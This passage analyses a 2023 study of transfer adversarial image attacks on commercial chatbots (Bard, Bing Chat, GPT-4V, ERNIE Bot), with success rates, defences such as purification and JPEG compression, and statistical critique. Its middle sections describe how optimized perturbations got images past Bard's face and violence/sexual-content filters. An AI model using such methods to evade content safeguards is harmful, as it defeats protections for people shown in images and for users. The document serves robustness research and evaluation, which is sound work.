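Dong and colleagues took 100 photographs from the NIPS (now NeurIPS) 2017 competition set, which the earlier trial had also used. The perturbation budget was again 16/255, but the optimization ran for 500 rounds, compared with ten in the main experiments on classifiers. If the other settings stayed the same, each image took about 10,500 gradient calculations per surrogate, up from 210. The attacker runs all of these calculations on their own computers, and Bard's owner sees only the finished image.

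An attack counted as successful only if Bard misidentified the main object. A wrong number of objects or an invented background detail was not enough. This excluded ordinary errors that Bard made without an attack, such as the miscounted cars that Qin and colleagues had recorded in July.

Because there were 100 photographs, each percentage in the results is also a number of images.

| Images shown to Bard | Main object wrong | Rejected |
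|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 0% | 1% |
| Image embedding attack | 22% | 5% |
| Text description attack | 10% | 1% |

Bard named the main object correctly in every unaltered photograph that it agreed to describe. This is the main improvement on the earlier trial, because it shows that Bard's everyday errors probably didn't cause the 22 wrong answers. In one of those answers, Bard described a giant panda as a woman. Bard still described about three-quarters of the images from the embedding attack correctly.

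Chen and colleagues had counted 12 misdescriptions in 100 images at the same budget. The longer optimization may explain much of the rise to 22, but Dong and colleagues also sorted the answers differently. Chen and colleagues put 27 of their 100 images in a separate category called blindness, while Dong and colleagues reported only wrong descriptions and rejections in September. Some answers that would have counted as blindness in the earlier trial may have counted as wrong descriptions in September, and ten such answers would account for the whole difference. Google may also have changed Bard between the two trials.

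### How much each encoder added

Dong and colleagues tested whether three encoders worked better than one by repeating the embedding attack on 20 images with each encoder alone, then each pair, then all three.

| Surrogate encoders | Success rate on Bard | Images out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0–5% | 0 or 1 |
| Two | 10–15% | 2 or 3 |
| Three | 20% | 4 |

The rate rises at each step, as the theory of ensembles predicts, but a change in Bard's answer to one photograph moves it by five percentage points, the difference between 10% and 15%.

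Images made on any single encoder misled Bard on at most one photograph, so the three encoders used separately misled it on at most three. Images made on all three encoders together misled it on four. At least one photograph therefore needed an attack on more than one encoder, unless Bard's answers changed from one upload to the next.

The low scores for single encoders also suggest that none of the three closely resembled whatever Bard used to process images. In the experiments on classifiers, an ensemble that contained a near copy of the target succeeded almost every time, which did not happen with Bard.

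This comparison concerns only the number of encoders, so it cannot show whether CWA combines them better than a plain average would. The only evidence on that point for Bard is the earlier trial, which compared SSA-CWA with SSA alone on 100 images.

Dong and colleagues also checked whether the images depended on the wording of the question. They report that the images still misled Bard with other prompts, but they give no numbers. One would expect images from the embedding attack to work across prompts, because the attack's formula contains no prompt. Images from the text description attack could be more sensitive to wording, because the attacker optimizes them using one particular prompt q.

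### The same images on three other products

Dong and colleagues then uploaded the images from the embedding attack to other chatbots. They did not optimize anything for these chatbots, so every success came from transfer.

| Product | When Dong and colleagues tested it | Main object wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bard | 10–15 September 2023 | 22% |
| Bing Chat | by 21 September 2023 | 26% |
| ERNIE Bot | by 21 September 2023 | 86% |
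| GPT-4V | 13 October 2023 | 45% |

Bing Chat also rejected 30% of the images, compared with 5% for Bard. It described a bald eagle in one image as a cat and a dog. ERNIE Bot misidentified the main object in most of the images, which were built without any knowledge of its design.

Dong and colleagues added the GPT-4V result to the second version of their paper, posted the day after the test, but the conclusion still lists only Bing Chat and ERNIE Bot as the other products that the images misled.

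The abstracts also differ for the version published at a NeurIPS workshop in New Orleans on the robustness of zero- and few-shot learning in foundation models. In one listing, Dong and colleagues describe their subject as commercial chatbots in general, with Bard as a representative, and report the 45% figure for GPT-4V. The abstract on the conference's own site keeps the narrower focus on Bard and omits GPT-4V, so it covers three products instead of four.

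The four rates come from the same images and the same rule for success, so they are easier to compare than rates from separate studies. They describe the products only as they were when tested, and GPT-4V was tested about a month after Bard. Bing Chat and Bard differ by only four images, which is too few to rank one above the other, but the gap between ERNIE Bot and the other three is far too large to raise that doubt.

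### Similar encoders, different language models

Dong and colleagues suggest that the embedding attack works better because multimodal chatbots have similar vision encoders but different language models. An image that disturbs one encoder would then be likely to disturb another, while an image tuned to make one language model produce a certain sentence would be less effective on a different language model.

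The idea is plausible and fits what Zhao and colleagues had seen on open models, where images optimized toward a target text also transferred worse than images optimized toward a target picture.

The two attacks on Bard differ in more than whether they rely on a language model. The text description attack pulls the image towards one false sentence, although any wrong object would have counted as a success, so it may use part of its perturbation budget on details that don't affect the score. Its three surrogate chatbots also have hardly any variety in their encoders, because MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP both reuse BLIP-2's vision encoder. The other attack used ViT-B/16, CLIP and BLIP-2's encoder, which were trained separately. Any of these differences could produce a gap like 22% against 10%, and Dong and colleagues did not vary them one at a time.

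Google's account of Bard gives little support to the idea either. Krawczyk and Subramanya had linked Bard's image input to Google Lens, which leaves open whether Bard used an encoder like CLIP.

The same 100 images produced failure rates from 22% to 86% across the four chatbots. If all four had vision encoders much like the surrogates, the images would corrupt their embeddings to a similar degree, and one would expect broadly similar rates. Differences in the language models might account for some of the range, since one model may identify the right object from a damaged embedding more often than another. The products may also resize or compress uploads differently, which can weaken a perturbation before it reaches the encoder. Differences between the encoders, with ERNIE Bot's the closest to the surrogates, would explain such a wide range at least as easily.

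The explanation remains a conjecture without a direct test. Researchers could have run one on open models by attaching different language models to the same vision encoder and checking whether the text description attack weakened while the embedding attack kept its strength.

### Why GPT-4V failed more often than Bing Chat

GPT-4V and Bing Chat both drew on GPT-4, but the adversarial images succeeded on 45% of attempts with GPT-4V and 26% with Bing Chat. Dong and colleagues noticed that GPT-4V tended to describe an adversarial image vaguely where Bing Chat declined to describe it. Only the vague descriptions could count as successes, when they got the main object wrong.

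Bing Chat might have misdescribed as many images as GPT-4V if it had not rejected any. It rejected 30 images and misdescribed 26 of the 70 it accepted. To match GPT-4V, it would have had to misdescribe 19 of the 30 rejected images, or nearly two-thirds, compared with just over a third of those it accepted. But the attack may well have distorted the rejected images most.

This explanation has better support than the one about encoders, because Dong and colleagues could read the answers and count the rejections. But the totals alone cannot show that the rejections caused the difference. Both products received the same images, so one could check how GPT-4V described each image that Bing Chat rejected. If GPT-4V misdescribed most of them, the explanation would hold. If GPT-4V's errors were mainly on images that Bing Chat had described correctly, the difference would need another cause, perhaps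 a different version of the model or changes during the weeks between the tests.

Vague answers also make the scoring less certain. "A man on a horse" is plainly wrong for a picture of a castle, but "a colourful, abstract scene" names no object, so two careful readers might disagree on whether it gets the main object wrong. The more often a chatbot answers vaguely, the more the attack's success rate depends on how strictly readers apply the rule. If vagueness was typical of GPT-4V, as Dong and colleagues say, this affects its 45% more than Bard's 22%.

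### Defences that Dong and colleagues proposed

Dong and colleagues called the task of causing wrong descriptions "not very harmful in some sense" and worried more about jailbreaks. The earlier studies they discuss had used images to jailbreak only models whose parameters the attacker had, and Dong and colleagues left black-box jailbreaks of commercial products for future work. Their closest tests were on Bard's filters for faces and for violent or sexual pictures, which their images could also get past.

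They expect images to be harder to defend than text because pixel values form a continuous space. An attacker can adjust each of many thousands of values by a small amount, whereas changing a sentence means swapping whole characters or words, which a reader may notice.

Dong and colleagues call adversarial training arguably the most effective defence, but doubt that it suits very large models. It tends to lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, and it often takes ten times as long as standard training, which is already expensive at this scale. A model that resists small changes to every pixel can also fail against attacks limited by a different measure, such as the ℓ2 norm, which limits the total squared change and so allows large changes to a few pixels.

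"How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?" favours defences that clean an image before the model receives it, because a company can add such a step to an existing product without retraining. Its main example is purification with a diffusion model, an image generator that adds noise to a picture and then removes it, in the hope of removing the perturbation too.

The case for purification as a defence is weaker than Dong and colleagues' discussion suggests. In their classifier experiments, SSA-CWA had already beaten DiffPure, a purification defence, though the surrogates included a close relative of the defended model. Dong and colleagues did not try purification on the Bard images. Nobody outside Google could have built it into Bard, but they could have purified the images themselves before uploading them and counted how many still fooled Bard.

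### How the press reported the study

The study reached a wider public around the time of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, in early November 2023. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese scientists' attack on ChatGPT shows how criminals can use weak spots* names ChatGPT in its headline but gives success rates only for Bard, Bing Chat and ERNIE Bot. It omits the 45% rate for OpenAI's GPT-4V. The reporter may have worked from the study's first abstract or its conclusion, both of which leave out GPT-4V.

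The newspaper also linked the rates to 200 adversarial images. Dong and colleagues released 200 with their code, but they measured the rates on 100. The newspaper also said they believed criminals could use the weaknesses "to produce harmful content". The paper's warning is narrower and concerns a user who gets Bard to describe a violent or pornographic picture that its filter should have stopped, so the harmful content is already in the picture.

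The Decoder, a news site about AI, did include GPT-4V in its coverage, and it mentioned that Bing Chat had rejected 30% of the altered images. But it wrongly described the text description attack as a jailbreak, a way of getting models to answer requests they should refuse. The attack changes what a chatbot writes about an ordinary photograph that it would have described anyway.

The site also reported that GPT-4V did worse than Bard because it often gave vague descriptions instead of blocking the request. That reasoning fits Bing Chat, which rejected 30 of 100 images, but not Bard, which rejected five. Even if Bard had misdescribed all five, the share it misdescribed would have reached 27%, far below GPT-4V's 45%.

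## The filters that Bard and Bing Chat put in front of images

Bard refused to describe pictures of people and pictures with violent or sexual content, and Bing Chat refused 30 of the 100 altered photographs. Dong and colleagues tested Bard's filters by altering pictures of the kinds it normally refused and counting how many it then described.

### What the products refused

When Dong and colleagues uploaded a photograph of a face, Bard replied, "Sorry, I can't help with images of people yet." When they uploaded a violent picture, of soldiers with guns, it said it couldn't process the file. They concluded that Bard had at least two filters, one for faces and one for toxic images (violent, bloody or pornographic). They could see only Bard's replies, so they did not know what kind of program made either decision.

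Krawczyk and Subramanya had announced image prompts in July partly as help with writing captions, but the face filter heavily restricted this use, since Bard would not caption a photograph if it found a face in it. The word "yet" suggests that Google saw the restriction as temporary.

Bing Chat rejected one of the 100 photographs before they were altered and 30 afterwards, so the perturbation must have caused nearly all of the later rejections. Dong and colleagues say that Bing Chat found noise in these images, but they do not show an example or explain whether a separate program looked for noise or the language model itself declined to answer. GPT-4V rejected none of the same images, although both products drew on GPT-4. Microsoft may have added its own check or instruction, or it may have been running a different version of the model.

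An advantage of this defence is that users can see a refusal and try another picture, whereas they may never notice that a confident description is wrong. However, it missed 70 of the 100 adversarial images, and even a low rate of false alarms matters when most uploads are harmless. Suppose one upload in 1,000 is adversarial. Out of 100,000 uploads, a filter with Bing Chat's rates would stop 30 of the 100 adversarial images and also reject 999 ordinary ones, so about 97% of its rejections would be mistakes. The false alarm rate comes from a single rejected photograph, and the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower.

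### What OpenAI and Microsoft documented

OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-4V, the *GPT-4V(ision) System Card*, on 25 September 2023, less than three weeks before Dong and colleagues tested the model. OpenAI's restrictions on faces were narrower than Google's. GPT-4V accepted pictures of people but refused certain questions about them, such as who they were, their age or race, or what job they had when the picture gave no clue. OpenAI reported that the model refused more than 98% of requests to identify someone and, after further training, 100% of requests for conclusions that the picture did not support.

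OpenAI reused the moderation it had built for its image generator, DALL·E, to detect explicit uploads. It also ran a text-recognition tool on each image and scored any words it found, because a user could photograph a forbidden question instead of typing it. To test this, OpenAI turned known text jailbreaks into screenshots. On a set of screenshots of requests the model should refuse, the model and the surrounding system together reached OpenAI's target of a 100% refusal rate.

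OpenAI uses the term "adversarial images" for pictures with text laid over them, and it reports no test of small, optimized pixel changes. In discussing image jailbreaks, it cites a 2023 paper by Qi and colleagues, who did optimize images in this way, but only to support the point that users can put part of a jailbreak into a picture. GPT-4V's behaviour in October is consistent with this gap in the reported testing. It rejected none of the altered photographs and misdescribed 45 of them.

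According to Microsoft (2024), Copilot in Bing handles faces in a third way, blurring them in an uploaded image before sending it to the AI model. The model may still recognize a famous basketball player from the jersey number and the court. Microsoft also describes classifiers that flag harmful text in searches, prompts and answers. Neither measure would make the product reject a noisy photograph of an eagle, so they do not explain the 30 rejections. The page was also last updated in February 2024, five months after the test.

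These differences affect what an attacker could gain by hiding a face. When Bard's filter missed a face, Bard gave a description that Google did not want it to give. On Copilot, a missed face would presumably reach the model unblurred. GPT-4V's published safeguards for people depended on the question as well as the picture, so defeating a face detector would not be enough to get an answer. Dong and colleagues tested only Bard's filters, so their results cannot be applied to the other two products.

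### Hiding faces from Bard

A face detector examines many regions of a picture and gives each a confidence score for containing a face. Dong and colleagues used SSA-CWA to alter each photograph so that three public detectors, serving as surrogates, gave lower scores. They randomly chose 100 portraits from each of two collections: FFHQ, which holds 70,000 images of 1024 by 1024 pixels, and LFW (Labeled Faces in the Wild), which holds 13,233 pictures of celebrities at 250 by 250 pixels. They uploaded the altered versions to Bard by hand and counted an attack as successful if Bard described the image instead of refusing it.

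| Altered portraits | Described at ε = 16/255 | Described at ε = 32/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 from FFHQ | 4% | 7% |
| 100 from LFW | 8% | 38% |

Dong and colleagues do not say how many of these portraits Bard would have described unaltered. Detectors sometimes miss faces, for example when a person is turned away or wearing sunglasses. If Bard's filter ordinarily missed 4 of the 100 FFHQ portraits, the attack at 16/255 had no effect on that set. In their main test, they uploaded the unaltered photographs as a baseline, and doing the same here would have taken 200 more uploads.

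The 38% for LFW is much stronger evidence. An alteration designed to hide a face is unlikely to make the face easier to find, so the filter would probably have missed no more than 8 of these portraits unaltered, the number it let through at the smaller budget. That leaves about 30 images that got through because of the larger perturbation. Random noise of the same size might also have got some of these through, but Dong and colleagues did not test it. The larger budget also tends to damage the picture visibly.

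Dong and colleagues suggest that the attack works better on images with lower resolution. This could happen if Bard shrank large pictures before detecting faces, because each pixel of the smaller version would average several original ones, and changes in opposite directions would partly cancel out. But they compared only two collections, which also differ in the people shown and probably in pose and lighting. Bard's image feature drew on Google Lens, which may have treated well-known published pictures differently from private portraits. Shrinking the FFHQ portraits to 250 by 250 pixels and repeating the test would have separated the effect of resolution from these other differences.

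The scoring is also of little use for judging privacy, because it counted any description as a success, accurate or not, and did not measure how often Bard identified the right person. In one published example, Bard took the altered portrait for a promotional poster for a 2006 album by the singer Lee Hyori.

### Violent and sexual pictures

For the toxicity filter, Dong and colleagues reused the attack that had worked best on image descriptions, which pushes an image's embedding away from its original value. They chose it because some public toxicity detectors are simple classifiers placed on top of an encoder such as CLIP. The classifier receives only the embedding, multiplies each of its numbers by a fixed weight, adds up the results and flags the image if the total is high enough.

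A simplified example shows how moving an image's embedding can change whether the filter blocks it. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, a and b, and the filter blocks any image for which 2a − b − 3 is above zero. A violent picture at (3, 1) scores 2, so the filter blocks it. If a perturbation moves the embedding to (1, 2), the score falls to −3 and the picture passes. Moving it the same distance to (5, 2) raises the score to 5, further above the threshold. The attack optimizes for distance regardless of direction, so it would probably work on some images and fail on others.

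Bard described 36 of the 100 images that Dong and colleagues had collected by hand and altered within a budget of 16/255, the same as in the main test. This suggests, but does not prove, that Bard's filter relied on features similar to those of the surrogates. The same kind of attack on ordinary photographs had raised Bard's rejections from 1 to 5 in 100, and Dong and colleagues say its defences wrongly rejected some of those images. That fits the idea that changing an image's embedding can make a filter reject a harmless picture as well as accept a harmful one.

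Dong and colleagues again give no pass rate for the unaltered pictures, and this may matter more here than for faces. Whether a picture contains a face is usually clear, but people disagree about what counts as violent, and a filter can reasonably let some borderline pictures through. The set mixed violent, bloody and pornographic images, and they do not give separate results for each type. If Bard already accepted many of the milder violent images, the attack itself would be responsible for well under 36 images getting through.

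An attacker who wants a description of a forbidden picture also needs Bard to see it correctly once it is past the filter, but the perturbation disturbs the embedding that a chatbot would normally use for this. Dong and colleagues argue that an image can still pass the filter and get an accurate description, because the attack misled Bard's descriptions only some of the time (22% in the main test). They show examples but do not say how many of the 36 images did so. The images whose embeddings moved furthest were probably the most likely both to pass and to be misread, so applying the 22% rate to these 36 images would probably understate the errors.

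### Were the filters easy to evade?

Dong and colleagues write in their introduction and conclusion that adversarial images could "easily" evade Bard's defences. In their abstract they claim only that the defences were vulnerable, which fits the results better. At the budget they used for their headline figures, Bard refused 92 of the 100 LFW portraits and 96 of the 100 from FFHQ. The evidence for "easily" comes from the toxicity filter and from LFW portraits at double the budget.

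The face filter may have held up better because an attacker has to change more scores to get past it. A detector that scores many regions will still find a face if one region stays above the threshold, while a classifier that gives the whole image one score can be fooled by changing that score. The surrogates may also have resembled Bard's toxicity filter more closely than its face detector, and the test cannot separate these explanations.

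How much a given pass rate matters also depends on the attacker's goal. A rate of 4% or 8% is of little use to someone who wants a description of one particular person's photograph, because that photograph has to pass. A filter that lets through about a third of images is weak against someone who wants Bard to describe violent pictures in general and may not care which ones pass. The missing baseline limits both conclusions, because a filter that performs poorly on unaltered pictures needs a different repair from one that fails only under attack.

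### Cleaning the image before the model sees it

Dong and colleagues favoured defending against these attacks by cleaning uploaded images, chiefly with diffusion purification. JPEG compression is an alternative that takes less computation. It discards fine detail that people hardly notice but that may contain much of the perturbation. SSA-CWA had already beaten both kinds of defence in tests on classifiers, and later researchers tried the defences on chatbots.

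Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, tested four ways of cleaning images against their own untargeted transfer attack, which concentrates the perturbation on the parts of a picture that matter most to its caption. The selected results below are the percentages of altered images on which the attack succeeded, so lower figures mean a better defence. DiffPure is a widely used version of diffusion purification, and NRP cleans the picture with a neural network.

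| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | LLaVA | OpenFlamingo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6 | 12.4 | 55.4 | 99.6 |
| Fewer colour levels | 17.0 | 13.3 | 51.2 | 99.6 |
| JPEG compression | 8.4 | 8.8 | 34.2 | 74.4 |
| NRP | 10.0 | 11.2 | 35.8 | 78.6 |
| DiffPure | 12.6 | 10.4 | 31.0 | 54.0 |

DiffPure did best on average across the eight models tested, cutting the reported attack success rate from 43.25% to 25.83%, but plain JPEG compression did better on both commercial models. This may be because DiffPure damages pictures as it cleans them, so some of the remaining failures may come from the defence rather than the attack. Zhang, Bai and colleagues did not report how the models described unaltered pictures after cleaning, which would help to settle this.

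An AI model also judged whether each attack on a caption had succeeded. In a comparison of several such judges on 100 examples, pairs agreed about nine times in ten. That agreement is high enough to trust the large drop on OpenFlamingo, but it makes the difference between 12.6% and 10.0% on GPT-4o hard to interpret.

A more serious limit is that this test appears to have used the weaker version of the attack, with one CLIP encoder as a surrogate and a budget of 8/255, since the undefended rates match. When Zhang, Bai and colleagues used three CLIP encoders and varied the image during optimization, the attack succeeded on GPT-4o 80.0% of the time, and they report no defence results for that version. Halving a 16.6% success rate is useful, but it doesn't show that JPEG would halve an 80% rate. Images from SSA-CWA might be even harder to clean, because SSA already optimizes them across many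 random changes to their fine and coarse detail.

*Fighting Fire with Fire (F3)*, by Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), shows more clearly how much purification reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures. They attacked open models using the models' own gradients and asked them questions about ImageNet photographs. Without a defence, accuracy was 81.5% on unaltered photographs and 23.8% on attacked ones. DiffPure raised accuracy on attacked photographs to 59.9% but lowered it on unaltered ones to 62.3%.

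A company would have to clean every upload, since it does not know which ones are adversarial. If p is the share of uploads that are adversarial, accuracy is 81.5 − 57.7p without a defence and 62.3 − 2.4p with DiffPure. On these figures, DiffPure would improve overall accuracy only if p were above about 0.35, which is implausible for a public chatbot. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. A company worried about a few very harmful errors might accept lower overall accuracy, or use purification only where an attack was likely.

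DiffPure is also slow. In a test on the open model InstructBLIP, it raised the average score on attacked images from 28.88 to 61.64 but made answering roughly 50 times slower. Zhang, Xie and colleagues also point out that a diffusion model trained on one kind of picture can distort another, as when a model trained on natural scenes processes a face. Charts and scanned documents, which people often upload to chatbots, would raise the same difficulty. DiffPure also works at a fixed image size, while many newer chatbots accept varying sizes.

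They had a reason to stress these drawbacks, because they were proposing a rival method, F3. It adds further noise to the image, guided by how the language model's attention shifts when the image changes slightly. At one setting, F3 scored 74.7% on unaltered ImageNet photographs and 62.8% on attacked ones, better than DiffPure on both, and in the InstructBLIP test it made answering only about four times slower. But it lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures, and on InstructBLIP it recovered less than DiffPure, reaching 52.52.

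Cleaning also works less well when attackers expect it, because they can account for steps such as compression while optimizing the image. Against such attacks, one version of LLaVA scored 33.02 with JPEG compression and 43.08 with random resizing and padding, compared with 76.19 on unaltered images. These figures are probably too pessimistic for transfer attacks on a chatbot, since attackers rarely know exactly how a closed product processes an upload. But a company cannot rely on keeping its method secret, especially one as common as JPEG.

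DiffPure is harder to assess because a full test takes so much computing. Zhang, Xie and colleagues estimate that a standard attack designed for randomized defences would take at least 25 hours on a single graphics processor against a model protected by DiffPure, so they used a shortened version with about a tenth of the model runs. A defence that survives the shortened attack may do worse against the full one, so the scores that favour purification are best read as upper limits.

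Adversarial training is not an easy defense either. Dong and colleagues doubted that it would suit very large models. Later work trains only the vision encoder, but Zhang, Bai and colleagues note that this still takes a great deal of data and computing, and that the gains often do not carry over fully to the whole chatbot.

Cleaning images before they reach the face and toxicity filters could protect the filters as well as the chatbot, as long as the cleaning did not distort a face so badly that the detector missed it. But cleaning would also remove the noise that Bing Chat apparently treated as a warning sign, so any check for noise would have to run on the original upload.

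## What the 2023 success rates can and cannot show

A company deciding whether to clean every uploaded image needs to know how often adversarial images would work without that defence. For commercial chatbots in 2023, the usual answer comes from Dong and colleagues, who reported success rates of 22% for Bard, 26% for Bing Chat, 45% for GPT-4V and 86% for ERNIE Bot. Each rate is based on 100 photographs from one collection, scored by one rule, and they report no repeated uploads apart from a check with other prompts. The rates are good evidence that the attack worked, but weaker evidence about which product resisted it best.

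### Errors on altered and unaltered photographs

A rate measured on 100 images is an estimate, and another 100 photographs would have given a somewhat different one. A 95% interval gives the range of underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with the count. The Wilson interval, which suits small samples and counts near zero, runs between the two values of

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

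where p is the observed share, n is the number of images and z is 1.96. For Bard, with p = 0.22 and n = 100, it runs from 15% to 31%. The simpler textbook formula would give Bard's clean error rate, 0 out of 100, an interval of zero width, as if Bard could never make a mistake. The Wilson interval gives 0 to 4%.

Dong and colleagues published no intervals. The ones below are calculated from their counts and rounded to whole percentages.

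| Product | Main object wrong, unaltered photographs | Main object wrong, altered photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Bard | 0% (0–4%) | 22% (15–31%) |
| Bing Chat | 2% (1–7%) | 26% (18–35%) |
| GPT-4V | 0% (0–4%) | 45% (36–55%) |
| ERNIE Bot | 4% (2–10%) | 86% (78–91%) |

For every product, the whole interval for altered photographs lies well above the one for unaltered photographs. Images made on open models, without querying any of the four closed products, therefore caused many errors in those products. This is the study's firmest result, and it doesn't depend on precise rates. Even if every error on the unaltered photographs recurred on the altered ones, the attack would still account for 24 of Bing Chat's 26 errors and 82 of ERNIE Bot's 86.

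*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes adversarial testing used as an "existence proof" from adversarial testing used as a measurement. A few clear examples are enough to show that a failure can happen. Comparing two systems by their success rates requires that the rates estimate the same thing and that the scoring be equally accurate for both.

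The intervals account for chance in the draw of 100 photographs from the competition set of 1,000 and in the answers, but they don't cover other kinds of picture. Clean error rates of 0–4% suggest that these photographs were easy, usually with one obvious object. Crowded street scenes or scanned documents might be easier or harder to attack, and the study doesn't show which.

### Which rankings hold

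Dong and colleagues concluded that Bard was the most robust of the products and ERNIE Bot the least. The Decoder repeated the ranking and wrote that Bard could be fooled with a success rate of "up to 22 percent". But 22 percent was an estimate, not a maximum, and the true success rate against Bard on photographs like these could plausibly have been close to a third.

ERNIE Bot was clearly the least robust of the four, since the interval for its attack success rate starts at 78% and the next highest interval ends at 55%. The order of Bard and Bing Chat is uncertain because their intervals overlap almost completely, and the interval for the four-point difference between them runs from about −8 to +16 points.

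Because both products received the same images, a more precise comparison is possible in principle. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two models question by question when both have answered the same set. Here, only the images that fooled one product but not the other would count. The published totals do not identify these images, but they limit how many there could be.

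Even a complete record of which images each product misread could not have shown whether Bard or Bing Chat was harder to fool. The evidence for ranking Bard first would be strongest if Bing Chat misread all 22 images that Bard misread, plus four more, because all four disagreements would then favour Bard. But four coin tosses land all heads or all tails one time in eight, so even this would be weak evidence. With any less overlap, some disagreements would favour Bing Chat and the evidence would be weaker still.

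The gap between Bard and GPT-4V also holds under the opposite and least favourable assumption, that the two products misread entirely different images. In that case, GPT-4V alone misreads 45 images and Bard alone misreads 22. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven less than one time in 100. For Bing Chat and GPT-4V the figure is about three in 100, so this ranking also holds on the paper's own scoring, though not on every reasonable alternative.

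The embedding attack's lead over the text description attack on Bard is also fairly secure. The embedding attack scored 22%, with an interval of 15–31%, and the text description attack scored 10%, with an interval of 6–17%. The intervals overlap, but Dong and colleagues tried both attacks on the same photographs, so chance could easily explain the gap only if the two attacks fooled Bard on almost entirely different ones. That is unlikely if some photographs are easier to attack than others.

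The test of how many encoders to attack is much smaller, with 20 images. Attacking all three encoders together fooled Bard on 4 of them (95% interval 8–42%), while attacking one of the encoders alone fooled it on none. The two attacks again had different results on four images, and the three-encoder attack succeeded on all four. If the attacks were equally effective, chance would produce a split this one-sided, in either direction, one time in eight.

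The seven combinations that Dong and colleagues tested are stronger evidence together than any single comparison between them. They tried three single encoders, three pairs and the full set. Every pair beat every single encoder, and the full set beat every pair. If the number of encoders made no difference and the seven scores were equally likely to fall in any order, this arrangement would occur one time in 140. More encoders probably did help, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

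### Refusals and blindness

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a security company's research lab, argues that a measured success rate always depends on more than the model. It also depends on the attack method, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the tester's sampling, so changing one of these can change the rate while the model stays the same.

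Bing Chat rejected 30 of the altered images, and Dong and colleagues counted each rejection as a failed attack. This makes sense if the attacker wants a false description, because a refusal doesn't provide one. Bing Chat's error rate when it did answer was 26 out of 70. For a user who wants a photograph described, a refusal is also a failure, so the 30 refusals should be added to the 26 errors.

| Product | Wrong, out of all altered images | Wrong, out of images described | Wrong or refused, out of all altered images |
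|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | 22% (15–31%) | 23% (16–33%) | 27% (19–36%) |
| Bing Chat | 26% (18–35%) | 37% (27–49%) | 56% (46–65%) |
| GPT-4V | 45% (36–55%) | 45% (36–55%) | 45% (36–55%) |
| ERNIE Bot | 86% (78–91%) | 86% (78–91%) | 86% (78–91%) |

In the first column, Bing Chat looks similar to Bard. In the second, it falls between Bard and GPT-4V, and the data are not enough to distinguish it firmly from either. In the third, it is clearly worse than Bard, and its rate is also higher than GPT-4V's, although those two intervals overlap. Bard has the lowest rate and ERNIE Bot the highest in every column, though Bard's rate is only slightly below Bing Chat's in the first.

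The 37% in the middle column flatters Bing Chat if the images it rejected were the most heavily disturbed ones.

The attack success rate in the earlier Bard trial also depends on what counts as a success. At the same perturbation budget, the rate is 12% (7–20%) if only the misdescriptions that Chen and colleagues recorded count, 39% (30–49%) if cases of "blindness" are added, and 43% (34–53%) if refusals are added too. The last two figures assume that no image falls under two headings. The choice of rule moves Bard's rate by 31 points, more than the reported gap between Bard and GPT-4V.

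Dong and colleagues had no category for blindness. GPT-4V's 45 errors included vague descriptions, and some of the 45 might have been counted as blindness in the earlier trial, so the 45% and the earlier 12% may not measure the same thing.

A wider rule that also counted invented details or wrong colours would have raised the success rates, but also the clean error rates.

### How accurately the answers were scored

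The paper does not explain who judged the answers, whether two people judged each one, how often they agreed, or whether they knew which photographs had been altered. These details don't matter for a clear error, such as describing a castle as two men, but they do for borderline answers, which were probably not spread evenly over the four products.

Chouldechova and colleagues give the arithmetic. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and FPR the share of failed attacks that the judge wrongly counts as successes. On average, the measured rate is

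TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Two systems with the same α can therefore score differently if the judge makes different mistakes on each. In one of the paper's examples, both systems have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. The paper is about jailbreaks, where the judge is often another program, but the formula also applies to human judges.

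Judging errors in the 2023 study would have to be large to explain the gap between GPT-4V and Bard. Suppose GPT-4V misread only 22 of the 100 images, like Bard, and the judges caught all 22. To reach 45, the judges would have had to mistakenly mark 23 of the other 78 answers wrong, or nearly three in ten. Careful judges would not do that with clear answers, but they might with vague ones, depending on how they read the rule. Three misjudged answers for each product, in opposite directions, would be enough to reverse the order of Bard and Bing Chat.

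Having a second person read each answer and counting the disagreements would have taken a few hours. The readers could also have been given only the text, without being told whether the picture it described had been altered.

### Noise of the same size

The unaltered photographs show how often each product fails without an attack, but not whether the optimization caused the extra failures. The attack makes a great many changes to each photograph, in a chosen direction, and the number of changes alone might cause some failures. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) warns that one attack may transfer better than another only because it changes the image more. The usual check is to upload the same photographs with random noise of the same size added, but Dong and colleagues report no such test.

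Kaur uses the same logic to argue that a success rate means little by itself. A test that succeeds 90% of the time against safe and unsafe models alike gives no evidence about which kind is being tested. Likewise, if random noise had misled GPT-4V on 40 of the 100 photographs, the 45% success rate would be evidence that GPT-4V handles grainy pictures badly, but very little evidence of transfer.

A small test with different encoders gives some evidence on whether distortion alone misled Bard. Images made on one encoder at a time misled it on 1 of 60 uploads, while images made on all three misled it on 4 of 20. If Dong and colleagues used the same budget in both cases, as their description implies, then distortion of that size seldom misled Bard by itself, and the content of the changes must have mattered. The comparison is imperfect because the budget limits only the largest change to a colour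 value, so the total amount of change may have differed.

No comparable results exist for the other three products, which received only the images made on all three encoders. This matters most for ERNIE Bot, where the 86% attack success rate could mean either that its encoder closely resembled one of the surrogates or that the product handled any heavily disturbed image poorly. These explanations would call for different repairs, and a hundred more uploads would have distinguished them.

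### Whether people would notice the changes

Dong and colleagues describe the noise as imperceptible but report no test with viewers. A limit of 16/255 is standard for transfer attacks, but according to *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026), it does not guarantee that people will miss the changes, and two images within the same limit can differ greatly in visual quality. The survey *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) describes changes limited in this way as often resembling irregular noise that is easy to see.

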